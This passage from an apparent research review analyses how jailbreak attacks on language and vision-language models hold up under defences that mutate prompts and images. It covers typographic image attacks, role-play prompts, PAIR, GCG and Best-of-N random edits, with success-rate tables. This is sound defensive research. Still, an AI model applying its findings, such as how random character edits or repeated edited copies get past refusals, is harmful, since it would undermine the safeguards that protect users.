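| LLaVA-1.5 | 92% | 92% | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

With noise added to the images, FigStep lost 5 of its 132 successes across the three models (4%), and the models lost 5 of their 65 correct answers on ordinary images (8%). The noise therefore reduced FigStep's success no more than it reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary images.

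Allowing five attempts may hide some weakening in the attack. If each attempt worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of five would work 99% of the time. Halving the rate per attempt to 30% would lower the chance of at least one success only to 83%.

Gong and colleagues attribute the result to the large font and high contrast. As a rough illustration, averaging the 100 pixels in a 10 × 10 piece of a letter reduces the noise from 100 to about 10, far less than the difference of 255 between black and white. A light blur also averages pixels, and it leaves the middle of a thick black stroke black.

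In *SmoothGuard*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) took their requests from MM-SafetyBench but replaced its images with a single optimized adversarial image, so they didn't test noise on typographic images. They sent LLaVA-1.5 the original and nine noisy copies, then took a majority vote, which cut the attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5%. Their noise was only about a quarter as strong as the noise on the FigStep images. The vote contributed to the drop, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

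### Small, blurred and rotated lettering

The most detailed tests come from Cisco. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) drew 1,000 harmful prompts as black text on white squares 1,024 pixels wide and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. The prompts already contained several kinds of text jailbreak. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted any that contained information that could help someone with harmful intent. The last two rows below show smaller fonts, and the others show changes to 20-pixel lettering.

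| Image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 20 pixels | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Half contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Moderate blur (σ = 2) | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
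| Heavy blur (σ = 5) | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| 8-pixel font | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 6-pixel font | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

The font-size results come from a separate experiment, in which requests in unchanged 20-pixel lettering succeeded 7.7%, 16.4%, 73.8% and 48.2% of the time. The two experiments' results for the same kind of image differ by up to 4.8 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. Noise, lower contrast and moderate blur had at most a slight effect.

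Heavy blur and 6-pixel lettering reduced compliance much more, but the amount depended on the model. Heavy blur cut Claude's compliance rate by 96%, Mistral's by 64% and Qwen3-VL's by 42%. With 8-pixel lettering, Mistral's rate was 92% of its rate with 20-pixel lettering, while GPT-4o's was less than half. A follow-up by Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, lists 6- and 8-pixel fonts, 90° rotation, heavy blur and the combined degradation as conditions with low success, but Mistral still complied with 67.9% of the prompts at 8 pixels.

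Some of Qwen3-VL's remaining successes may come from the lenient judge. Heavy blur and tiny lettering both left its success rate near 25%, which might suggest that the model gives some useful-looking answers without reading the request. But 90° rotation lowered the rate to 18.2%, so at least some of the successes under blur and tiny lettering must have another cause.

Attack success had less room to fall on GPT-4o and Claude because drawing the prompts as images had already lowered it. When typed, the same prompts worked 35.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 46.6% on Claude. On GPT-4o, drawing the prompts hurt GCG especially, cutting its success from 76.4% to 4.9%. Prompts from TAP, which uses a language model to write readable jailbreaks, fell from 71.2% to 38.4%. On Qwen3-VL, GCG prompts worked about equally well typed and drawn (71.6% and 72.9%), even though an image replaces all of a suffix's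 text tokens. These results don't establish that suffixes are brittle, because without results for the plain requests, we can't tell how much the suffixes contributed on either model.

### When the model can still read the words

Legibility alone doesn't explain the rotation results. A 90° turn removes nothing from a square image, and a person can still read it by tilting their head. Yet it cut the attack success rate by almost half on Mistral and by more than half on Qwen3-VL. The rate also fell by about half on Claude, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as relatively stable under rotation. Only GPT-4o showed little change, and its rate before rotation was just 6.0%.

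The 30° rotation is harder to interpret because it may also have cut off some words. Rotating a square image by 30° either pushes its corners out of the frame or requires a larger canvas, which makes the lettering smaller if the model then rescales the image.

The models might have misread the rotated words, or they might have read them and refused. Balakrishnan and Mendapara sorted the failures for 50 prompts under each condition:

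- With 6-pixel lettering, GPT-4o reported that it couldn't read the text in 35 cases and refused in 10.
- With heavy blur, Claude gave an empty response in 39 cases.
- With 90° rotation, GPT-4o refused in 28 cases and couldn't read the text in 12. Claude refused in 27 and gave an empty response in 13.

Tiny lettering and heavy blur defeated the attack mostly by making the words unreadable, which doesn't count as brittleness. Rotating the text could defeat the attack even when much of the request's meaning survived, because the models often recognized enough of it to refuse.

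Balakrishnan and Mendapara chose 50 prompts that worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded images, so the success rate for these images was zero by design. Since a model's replies vary, some of the prompts might have failed on another try even without rotation. GPT-4o's rate across all 1,000 prompts barely changed, so its 28 refusals don't show that rotation made it more cautious. The evidence of added caution is stronger for Claude because its overall rate halved.

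A useful control would be to ask each model to copy out the text in every altered image, then calculate attack success only for the images it could read. This wouldn't explain every failure, because a model can read an instruction without following it. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied commands hidden in pictures of documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied out 91% of the commands to append a marker to its answer but carried out only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied out 52% and carried out none. These commands were harmless, and the system prompt told the models to treat the documents as untrusted, so the test isn't equivalent to a jailbreak.

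FigStep also depends on more than putting readable text in an image. When Gong and colleagues put the original question in the image and asked for an answer, LLaVA-1.5 complied with none of the 50 questions and CogVLM with 4%. The full FigStep prompt succeeded on 92% of the questions with LLaVA-1.5 and 82% with CogVLM.

### Compression, shrinking, cropping and masking

The closest evidence on JPEG compression comes from a different task. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) covers words added to images to mislead models that judge whether an image is real or AI-generated. Compressing the images at qualities from 75 down to 25 raised the attack's success rate, as did shrinking them to between 90% and 50% of their size. The models also made more mistakes on images without added words, so the text may have gained influence only because the rest of the image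 became less clear. Still, this compression was much heavier than the compression that disabled the attacks on Qwen-VL.

Shrinking an image must eventually make the words unreadable. In the Cisco tests, success had nearly levelled off by 10 pixels for most of the models, which suggests that 20-pixel lettering could survive being shrunk to half its size but not to 30%. The comparison is only approximate because shrinking a finished image also blurs the letters.

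*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) describes a similar test of whether words written into an image could make a model reply "sorry". The success rate on the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 rose from 2% with 8-point text to 41.5% at 12 points and 68.8% at 20. Fading the largest text to a quarter of its opacity reduced the rate to 24.7%. Three smaller versions of LLaVA-1.6 never replied "sorry" at any text size.

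The effect of a crop depends on where it cuts. MM-SafetyBench images are 1,024 pixels wide, and a letter in their 90-pixel type takes up about 50 pixels. If the phrase begins at the left edge, a central crop to 90% of the width removes roughly its first letter, and a crop to 70% removes about three. A model could probably guess a long word after either crop, but a four-letter word would lose most of its letters to the second, leaving the product in the typed question unidentified. A crop that removed only blank margin should have almost no effect.

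Masking a few random pixels, as SmoothVLM does, would probably leave large letters readable, whereas covering the words removes the request. *QuISE* (2026) compares these approaches on words that mislead a model about what a picture shows. The added words reduced average accuracy from 88.9% on clean images to 57.1%. Deleting, covering or replacing the words, or corrupting their characters, restored it to 86.6%. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing their font, helped less.

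A defender can obscure the words in a picture without damaging the rest of it. *Dyslexify* (2025) tested this by using text-recognition software to find lettering and then blurring it heavily. On pictures without misleading text, the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Blurring would hurt performance much more on tasks that require reading, such as reading a receipt or a road sign.

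### How much change the words can take

Whether the meaning survives depends on the mutation, the model, the attack and the size of the letters. FigStep uses 80-pixel type, four times as large as the unaltered lettering in the Cisco tests. Relative to the letters, a blur of σ = 5 on FigStep is like a blur of σ = 1.25 on 20-pixel type, which is milder than the moderate blur that barely affected any of the four models. FigStep should therefore survive the heavy blur that nearly eliminated Claude's harmful answers, although the Cisco tests didn't include its images.

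People and models can also differ in which text they can read. In a test scored by an automated judge, Gong and colleagues replaced FigStep's usual font with handwriting. Success fell from 72% to 22% on MiniGPT-4 but only to 64% on LLaVA-1.5. With lettering almost the same colour as its background, which a person would struggle to see, the attack still worked 68% of the time on MiniGPT-4.

Typographic attacks therefore keep working under noise and mild blur, but rotation can disable them on some models while a person can still read the words. Random crops or masks may also hide the words in some copies of the image but not others. Even if the attack works on every copy the model can read, the model would then give different kinds of answers to the copies, which is the disagreement JailGuard checks for.

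## Role-play and other semantic attacks under rewriting

Rewriting a role-play jailbreak changes its words but keeps its story, so if the attack works because of the story, the rewritten copies should work too. Pratap and colleagues tested this on six open models, and rewriting didn't lower the attack success rate. But in older tests of PAIR, whose prompts are also readable, random typos combined with a majority vote cut success by about half or more. This difference is probably due in part to how the two experiments chose their prompts.

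### The audit's prompts and defences

Pratap and colleagues describe their study as an audit. Before looking at any results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what would happen if that assumption failed. Defences that rewrite prompts assume that a rewrite can break an attack while preserving the prompt's meaning. Pratap and colleagues expected this to fail for semantic jailbreaks, because these attacks work through their meaning. They also predicted that the rewritten copies of any one prompt would either all jailbreak the model or all fail to.

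Most of their 100 prompts came from public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and they wrote some themselves. One is a story about plane-crash survivors, several of them experts in dangerous subjects, who must answer a village's questions to get food and shelter. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters and ran on a local workstation. Llama Guard 3, a small model trained to recognize unsafe text, classified each reply by whether it meaningfully complied. Three people checked some of its labels, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. Some replies may also be hard to classify. For example, the plane-crash prompt ends with a request for a short answer if the model has understood, so a model could accept the role without providing anything harmful.

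Three of the defences alter copies of the prompt and take a majority vote. SmoothLLM swaps characters. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill in the gaps. Semantic smoothing, the audit's version of SemanticSmooth, uses seven rewritten copies. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Defence | Copies | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
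| None | – | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% of characters | 10 | 38% | 49% | 0–4% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 7 | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 7 | 32% | 62.5% | 0–1.5% |

None of the three lowered the success rate on both vulnerable models. The biggest change was on Granite, where self-denoised smoothing halved the rate (p < 0.001). This is the audit's best evidence that a mutation can disable semantic jailbreaks.

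Pratap and colleagues suggest that hiding tokens sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help Granite refuse. They also argue that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt almost determines the rest, so a model that fills the gaps rebuilds the attack. The second argument fits Phi-4 better than Granite. The refilled prompts may also have lost some of their original meaning, in which case their failure wouldn't count as brittleness. Errors ended 43 of the 600 runs with this defence, which makes the rates less certain.

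### Whether rewriting helped the attacker

With semantic smoothing, 192 of 1,200 conversations (16.00%) ended in a jailbreak, 2.67 percentage points more than without a defence. All but three of the 192 involved Phi-4 (64 of its 200 conversations) or Granite (125 of 200).

Pratap and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing occasionally expresses a request in a form that the model hasn't learned to refuse. They didn't test whether the rises on the two models were statistically significant, but the published counts are enough to do so. There were 100 conversations per model without a defence and 200 with semantic smoothing, so the standard error of the difference is

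SE = √(p(1 − p)(1/100 + 1/200)),

where p is the success rate in both sets combined. For Phi-4, this gives 5.6 points, and the rise of 8 points is 1.4 standard errors (p ≈ 0.15). For Granite, the rise of 6.5 points is 1.1 standard errors (p ≈ 0.28). Neither is clearly more than chance. The evidence is weaker still if the 200 conversations came from running the same 100 prompts twice, since two runs of one prompt tell us less than two different prompts.

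The audit's other results suggest that success rates can shift even when nobody changes the prompt. Erase-and-Check, another of the six defences, runs a safety filter on shortened versions of a prompt and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. It can block an attack but doesn't make the prompt more effective. Yet DeepSeek-R1 complied with none of the 100 prompts without a defence and 11% under Erase-and-Check. Gemma 4 went from zero to 5% under a filter that only measures perplexity. A jump from 0 to 11 in 100 is too large for ordinary sampling error, so something else probably differed between the runs. That difference could also have produced the smaller rises under semantic smoothing.

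Rewriting is unlikely to have reduced success by much. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3 to +19 points for Phi-4 and from −5 to +18 for Granite. The audit's prompts clearly withstood rewriting better than AutoDAN's did in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the individual votes matter

A stable success rate doesn't mean that the model gives the same kind of reply to every copy. Suppose that each of the 100 prompts, however someone rewrites it, has a 56% chance of getting a harmful answer from Granite. About three of the seven copies would then typically get a safe reply. The attack wins the vote if at least four copies succeed, which happens with probability

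Σ C(7, t) × 0.56ᵗ × 0.44⁷⁻ᵗ = 62.9%,

where t runs from 4 to 7. The measured rate was 62.5%. So Granite's result is what one would expect if the replies to its copies constantly disagreed. It's also compatible with perfect agreement, if 62.5% of the prompts always worked and the rest never did.

The same calculation for Phi-4 gives only 6%, far below the measured 32%, so some of its prompts must work more often than others, but each prompt need not always work or always fail. If 40% of the prompts worked on 60% of their copies and the others never worked, the rate would be 24% without a defence and about 28% with the vote, both within sampling error of the measured rates.

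Counting the votes for each prompt would tell these cases apart. If nearly every prompt had either seven safe replies or seven harmful ones, that would be direct evidence that rewriting rarely changed the outcome, which the success rate can't provide. Pratap and colleagues write that the votes did follow this pattern, which they call "bimodal". Their claim is plausible, but they give no counts for semantic smoothing, so readers can't yet check how many votes were split.

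Phi-4 and Granite would need separate counts, because the other four models refuse almost everything and would produce unanimous votes whatever rewriting did. A single unanimous vote is also fairly weak evidence. The audit's formula puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for seven matching verdicts at 0.025^(1/7), or 59%, so seven harmful replies out of seven are compatible with a prompt that fails on up to 41% of its rewrites. Unanimous votes across many prompts would be much stronger evidence.

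Even then, JailGuard might find that the replies differ, because one rewritten copy could produce a numbered list and another a scene with dialogue.

The audit reports vote counts only for Erase-and-Check. In each of 1,800 records, the safety filter gave every shortened version of the prompt the same verdict, which was safe in 84.28% of records and unsafe in 15.72%. Even deleting the last half of a prompt, 198 tokens on average, never changed the verdict. This suggests that, unlike in suffix attacks, the warning signs aren't concentrated at the end. But the filter only labeled shortened prompts, so these results don't show how a model would reply to rewritten ones.

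### Typos in PAIR's prompts

PAIR, described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses one language model, the attacker, to write readable jailbreaks for a target model by trial and error. The attacker sends a prompt to the target, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt failed, the attacker sees the prompt, the reply and the score, and tries again. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations for up to three rounds each and keeps a prompt that succeeds. Most of the successful prompts for Vicuna used role-play, which on its own found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks.

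Chao and colleagues call these prompts semantic. Two studies measured how often they worked against SmoothLLM with ten copies, one changing 5% of the characters and the other 10%:

| Target | Robey and colleagues, 5% | Chao and colleagues, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% → 47% | 88% → 39% |
| Llama 2 | 4% → 1% | 4% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 12% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 25% | 48% → 25% |

Attack success fell by roughly half on Vicuna and GPT-4, and by a factor of five or six on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also report a 29-fold drop on GPT-3.5, but that figure comes from the best of their 30 combinations of settings. Too few attacks succeeded on Llama 2 for the drop there to mean much.

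GCG did worse under the same 10% edits, with its success rate falling from 56% to 5% on Vicuna and from 57% to zero on GPT-3.5. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute PAIR's greater durability in their own tests to the meaning of its prompts. Prompt length may also explain part of their result. An example record in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists 3,564 prompt tokens for 30 PAIR queries, about 119 per query. A typical GCG suffix has around 20 tokens, so ten typos damage a much larger share of it.

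As with GCG, SmoothLLM's vote exaggerates the damage done by the typos. On GPT-3.5, about 16% of the originally successful prompts still succeeded after the vote at the 5% edit rate. If all the originally successful prompts were equally fragile, each edited copy would have worked about 40% of the time.

The judge may also have contributed to the drop. Both studies used the original Llama Guard to score PAIR's results, and when Chao and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 47% of jailbreaks. If the typos did not weaken the attack and the judge missed 47% of harmful replies at random, the attack would win only 45% of the votes, because the judge has to flag at least six of the ten replies as jailbreaks. The judge's errors alone could therefore halve the measured success rate.

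The true effect is probably smaller, because the judge had already detected a harmful reply to each successful prompt and would tend to detect similar ones. Finding out how much smaller would require checking the replies by hand. A larger comparison in *JailbreakBench* found that the same judge missed 60.9% of jailbreaks.

In *JailbreakBench*, hand-written role-play templates from the website Jailbreak Chat still succeeded 73% of the time on Vicuna defended by SmoothLLM, which adds typos to several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses.

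### What separates the two results

PAIR keeps only prompts that have already worked on the target model, so nearly any change in the outcome is from success to failure. The audit's 100 prompts became popular elsewhere, and Pratap and colleagues tested all of them on every model, including those that the model refused. A mutation could therefore turn a failure into a success as well as the reverse.

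Studies that discard failed prompts before testing small changes can get different results from studies that keep them, even if the prompts are equally fragile. Suppose a model answers half of all prompts, and tiny changes in wording decide which half. If a researcher tests 100 prompts and then adds a few typos to each, about 50 will work each time, though not the same 50. If the researcher first discards the 50 that failed, the typos will appear to reduce the number of working prompts from 50 to about 25. With SmoothLLM's vote over ten copies, the number would drop to about 19.

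A fairer comparison would count how many of the 56 prompts that Granite answered without a defence still succeeded in the vote after rewriting. The audit reports only totals, so its success rate could have stayed stable even if many prompts stopped working and many others started working.

The type of edit also matters, but its effect depends on the model. In Ji and colleagues' tests, PAIR survived a paraphrase better on GPT-3.5 than on Vicuna. With typos and a vote, it survived better on Vicuna, where it kept 44% to 57%, than on GPT-3.5, where it kept only 16% to 20%. In the audit, Granite was least vulnerable when the defence hid and refilled tokens, but the same defence made Phi-4 more vulnerable.

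GPT-3.5's large drop may be due to unusual text in the prompts. Robey and colleagues also tried a filter that blocks any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain request in the benchmark. Without editing any prompts, it cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 from 76% to 15%, but on Vicuna by only one percentage point. Most of the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 must therefore have been unusual text, even though PAIR is supposed to write fluently. Deleting words that aren't in a dictionary had no effect on their success, so gibberish probably wasn't what made them unusual. Under Pratap and colleagues' definition, which requires ordinary perplexity, many of these prompts might not count as semantic jailbreaks.

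Pratap and colleagues propose another explanation, based on how firmly a model refuses. They think typos leave a role-play story intact but disrupt the surface features of the text that safety training taught the model to react to. This may be enough to make a model comply if it was already close to doing so, but not if it refuses firmly. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM and the small changes in the four resistant models both fit this account. Phi-4's rise is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but with 30 combinations of model and defence, one or two results this strong would be expected by chance.

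Granite fits this explanation less well. It refused 44 of the 100 prompts without a defence, so weaker refusals should have raised the attack success rate, but the rate fell slightly. The explanation works better if a typo can change the outcome of individual prompts in either direction, so that one that barely succeeded might fail and one that was barely refused might succeed. On Granite, the two effects could have roughly cancelled out.

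This version also predicts that PAIR's prompts will be fragile if they only barely succeed, which seems more likely when PAIR needs many attempts. Successful searches averaged 10 queries on Vicuna, 24 on GPT-4, 33 on GPT-3.5 and 56 on Llama 2. After 10% edits, PAIR kept 44% of its success on Vicuna, 52% on GPT-4, 20% on GPT-3.5 and none on Llama 2. The results roughly fit this prediction, but four models are too few to establish it, and PAIR had only four successes on one of them before the edits.

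To measure how close each prompt is to the boundary, researchers could send it unaltered to the model 20 times, with the randomness in the model's replies switched on, and record how often the model complies. They could then do the same with one fixed set of typos or one paraphrase at a time. If the boundary explanation is right, success rates should change most for prompts that work about half the time and hardly at all for those that always or never work. Pratap and colleagues also predict that heavier edits should raise success further on borderline models, but their audit can't confirm this because they ran SmoothLLM at only one edit rate.

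## Random edits that turn refusals into answers

If a few typos can make a barely successful jailbreak fail, they might also make a model answer a request it had barely refused. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, using harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. They took the 450 requests in SORRY-Bench, which range from threats and malware to legal advice, and made 25 randomly edited copies of each. The edits changed, inserted or deleted characters amounting to 5% of the request's length, or inserted a single random string of that length.

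Vega and colleagues counted a request as answered if at least one, two or three of the 25 replies complied, depending on the type of edit. They chose these thresholds after labelling 1,220 sets of replies by hand. The models ran at temperature 0, so they always picked the most probable next token, and an unedited request would get the same reply every time.

Scattered character edits made more requests succeed on all 17 open models. The average rise ranged from 6.6 percentage points on a version of Llama 3 with extra safety training to 29.7 points on the very small Qwen 2 0.5B. On GPT-4o, deleting characters raised the share of answered requests from 34.9% to 44.2%. Inserting a single string usually had less effect than scattered edits. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered edits break up more of the request's tokens, leaving text that the model can still read but that differs from its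 safety training data.

These rises could come from having 25 tries, even if the average edited copy was no more likely to work. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of working, 22% of requests would get at least one answer in 25 tries. The paper reports both rates for Zephyr, a model with little safety training. Zephyr complied with 85.6% of unedited requests. With five random characters added at the end, it complied with 83.1% of copies on average, but 93.8% of requests got at least one answer in 25 tries.

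### Editing compared with asking again

An attacker can also send the same request 25 times and hope for a different reply. This works only if the model's replies vary, as they do at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The table compares the two methods, averaging results across the three kinds of scattered edit.

| Model | Unedited, temperature 0 | 25 edited copies, temperature 0 | Unedited 25 times, temperature 1 | 25 edited copies, temperature 1 |
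|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 28.7% | 26.0% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 35.6% | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 21.0% | 34.0% | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 85.7% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 36.9% | 40.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 65.8% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 59.9% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 96.2% | 98.0% | 96.4% |

At temperature 1, editing beat repetition on only two of the eight models. But the scoring favoured repetition, because an unedited request needed one compliant reply to count as a success, while an edited one needed two or three. If one is enough for both, editing wins on five models, by 4 to 20 points, and still loses on Llama 3.1 and Vicuna. However, that rule includes more of the judge's mistakes. It wrongly counted as successes 16% to 20% of the edited requests that had received no compliant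 reply, so the true effect is probably between the two results.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found a much clearer advantage for editing. They used heavier edits, 159 harmful requests and 500 tries per request, and they checked every apparent success by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edited copies got harmful answers to 56.6% of the requests, about 22 times the share for unedited copies. The edited share was 66.0% on GPT-4o and 23.5% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3.5 times the unedited share in both cases. (The paper's main text swaps the GPT-4o and Claude figures, and the figures here follow its cost table.) Claude answered only 0.6% of unedited requests on a single try, so repeating them unedited had little chance of success.

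### Noise on ordinary photographs

Random noise can have a similar effect on models that read images. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) paired 1,200 prompts that invite toxic text with an ordinary photograph, with and without added noise. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.1, roughly twice as strong as the noise that stopped the adversarial images from working on Qwen-VL. They also scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it answered ordinary questions about pictures.

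| Model | Toxic replies, clean image | Toxic replies, noisy image | Ordinary score, clean | Ordinary score, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 57.2% | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7% | 60.1% | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 44.1% | 26.7 | 24.0 |

The rises on InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4 are too large to be sampling error. Wang and colleagues also call the rise on LLaVA-1.5 significant, but 2.4 points is only about 1.2 standard errors if the two sets of replies are independent. The test measured toxic language, so it's weaker evidence about whether noise makes a model answer harmful requests, such as one for weapon instructions.

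Further training on noisy images nearly removed the effect of noise on MiniGPT-4, whose toxic share was 16.0% with a clean image and 16.5% with a noisy one. After safety training without added noise, InternVL2's toxic share fell to 27.7% with clean images but was still 39.9% with noisy ones, so the gap grew from 7 points to 12. This suggests that the model learned to behave more safely mainly with the kind of image it saw in training.

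Noise can also make an attack seem to work after purification has stopped it. Wang and colleagues took adversarial images made for MiniGPT-4 and purified them with an image-generating model, as Qi and colleagues had done. At a budget of 16/255, purification lowered the toxic share from 53.6% to 45.0%. Almost none of the remaining toxicity came from the attack, because a clean photograph that went through noise and the same purification gave 44.3%. Comparing the 45.0% with the 34.8% for an unaltered clean photograph would wrongly suggest that the attack kept about half of its added effect. Images with budgets of 32/255 and 64/255 also fell to about 45%, from 59.4% and 67.2%. The effect of noise may also explain why purification seemed incomplete in Qi and colleagues' test at 16/255.

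Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and two 2026 studies found less evidence that random edits increase jailbreak success. In Pratap and colleagues' audit, SmoothLLM's typos noticeably raised success only on Phi-4, although a vote over ten copies would hide occasional successes. In the Cisco tests, noise slightly lowered success on all four models.

### The same prompt a hundred times

Hughes and colleagues also tested how reliably a successful prompt works. They took edited prompts that had each produced a harmful answer once and sent each one another 100 times unchanged. The table gives the average share of harmful replies.

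| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| Average | 28.6% | 32.8% | 24.6% |

The paper's caption gives averages of 32% and 47% for text, which don't match the rows in its table. For spoken requests, Hughes and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash, repeating each one 200 times. The average success rate was about 15%, but the median was only about 2%, so half of the recordings that had worked once almost never worked again.

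At temperature 0, most text prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. The commercial services' replies still varied at that setting, partly because of small differences in how their computers carry out the calculations.

These rates are low because of how the prompts were selected. Let p be the chance that an edited copy works, which differs from copy to copy. A copy with twice the p is twice as likely to be the one that succeeds, so the expected success rate on a retest is

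R = (average of p²) / (average of p).

If every edited copy of a request had a 1% chance of working, a copy that worked once would work again 1% of the time. But if one copy in 50 worked half the time and the rest never did, the retest rate would be 50%, even though the average chance would still be 1%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 edited copies per request got harmful answers to only 41% of the requests, so a typical copy must work far less often than the 46% measured on retest. The successful edits evidently helped, but most of them didn't make a harmful answer the most likely reply.

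### Comparing against the unmutated prompt

An attack can look more brittle than it is because the model's replies are random. Suppose a tester collects 100 jailbreaks that have each worked once. When the tester sends them again unchanged, 30 work. When the tester adds a few typos to each, 25 work. The typos lowered success from 30% to 25%, so the attacks kept five-sixths of their success rate. A tester who skipped the unchanged resend would see a drop from 100% to 25% and wrongly attribute the other 70 points to the typos.

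Even the five-point difference may be chance, since its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) = 6.3 points.

The tester would need about 1,250 independent replies with the typos and another 1,250 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small at the usual 5% significance level.

A test of majority voting needs this control too. If ten identical copies of a prompt each succeed 30% of the time, the attack reaches the required six successes in 4.7% of votes. If adding typos lowers each copy's success rate to 25%, that figure falls to 2.0%. The defence would seem to have cut success from 100% to 2%, but voting on unedited copies would have cut it to 4.7%.

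Inconsistent replies also don't show that a mutation stopped an attack from working. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, eight unchanged copies would all get the same kind of reply only about 6% of the time (0.3⁸ + 0.7⁸). JailGuard could correctly flag such an attack even if mutation had no effect on it, and random variation can also cause false alarms on harmless requests. A plain harmful request may also get mixed replies, because some edits turn its refusal into an answer.

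A model run locally at temperature 0 should give an unchanged prompt nearly the same reply each time, so one control run is enough. At higher temperatures, or with a commercial service, the tester should send the mutated and unmutated prompts equally often and during the same period. The rate for unmutated prompts must come from fresh runs, not from the search's own record of successes, especially for attacks such as PAIR that keep a prompt after it has worked once.

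### Experiments that include the control

Hughes and colleagues included the control in a small brittleness test on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they sent the same successful recordings again, 14.57% of replies were harmful. They then recreated each recording with the same settings. The new files sounded identical, but over half of their numerical values differed slightly, and the rate fell to 9.66%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" to the request lowered the rate to 2.45%, and speeding up the speech by 10% cut it by a factor of ten.

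These recordings were brittle even by the stricter comparison, since the polite words removed about five-sixths of the success that remained on a retest. Without the control, success would have appeared to fall from 100% to 2.45%. The recordings came from random sampling until something worked, with no gradient or loss to guide the search, so an input can be fragile without being optimized the way GCG suffixes are.

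Some of the image experiments also allow for random variation. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* repeated its runs before and after compression, and Kim and colleagues measured how often answers changed without any perturbation. Sun and colleagues tested only patches that had already worked, so their 100% starting rate can't serve as a control. But random variation is unlikely to explain the whole drop they found, because some ways of altering the pixels lowered the rate much less than others.
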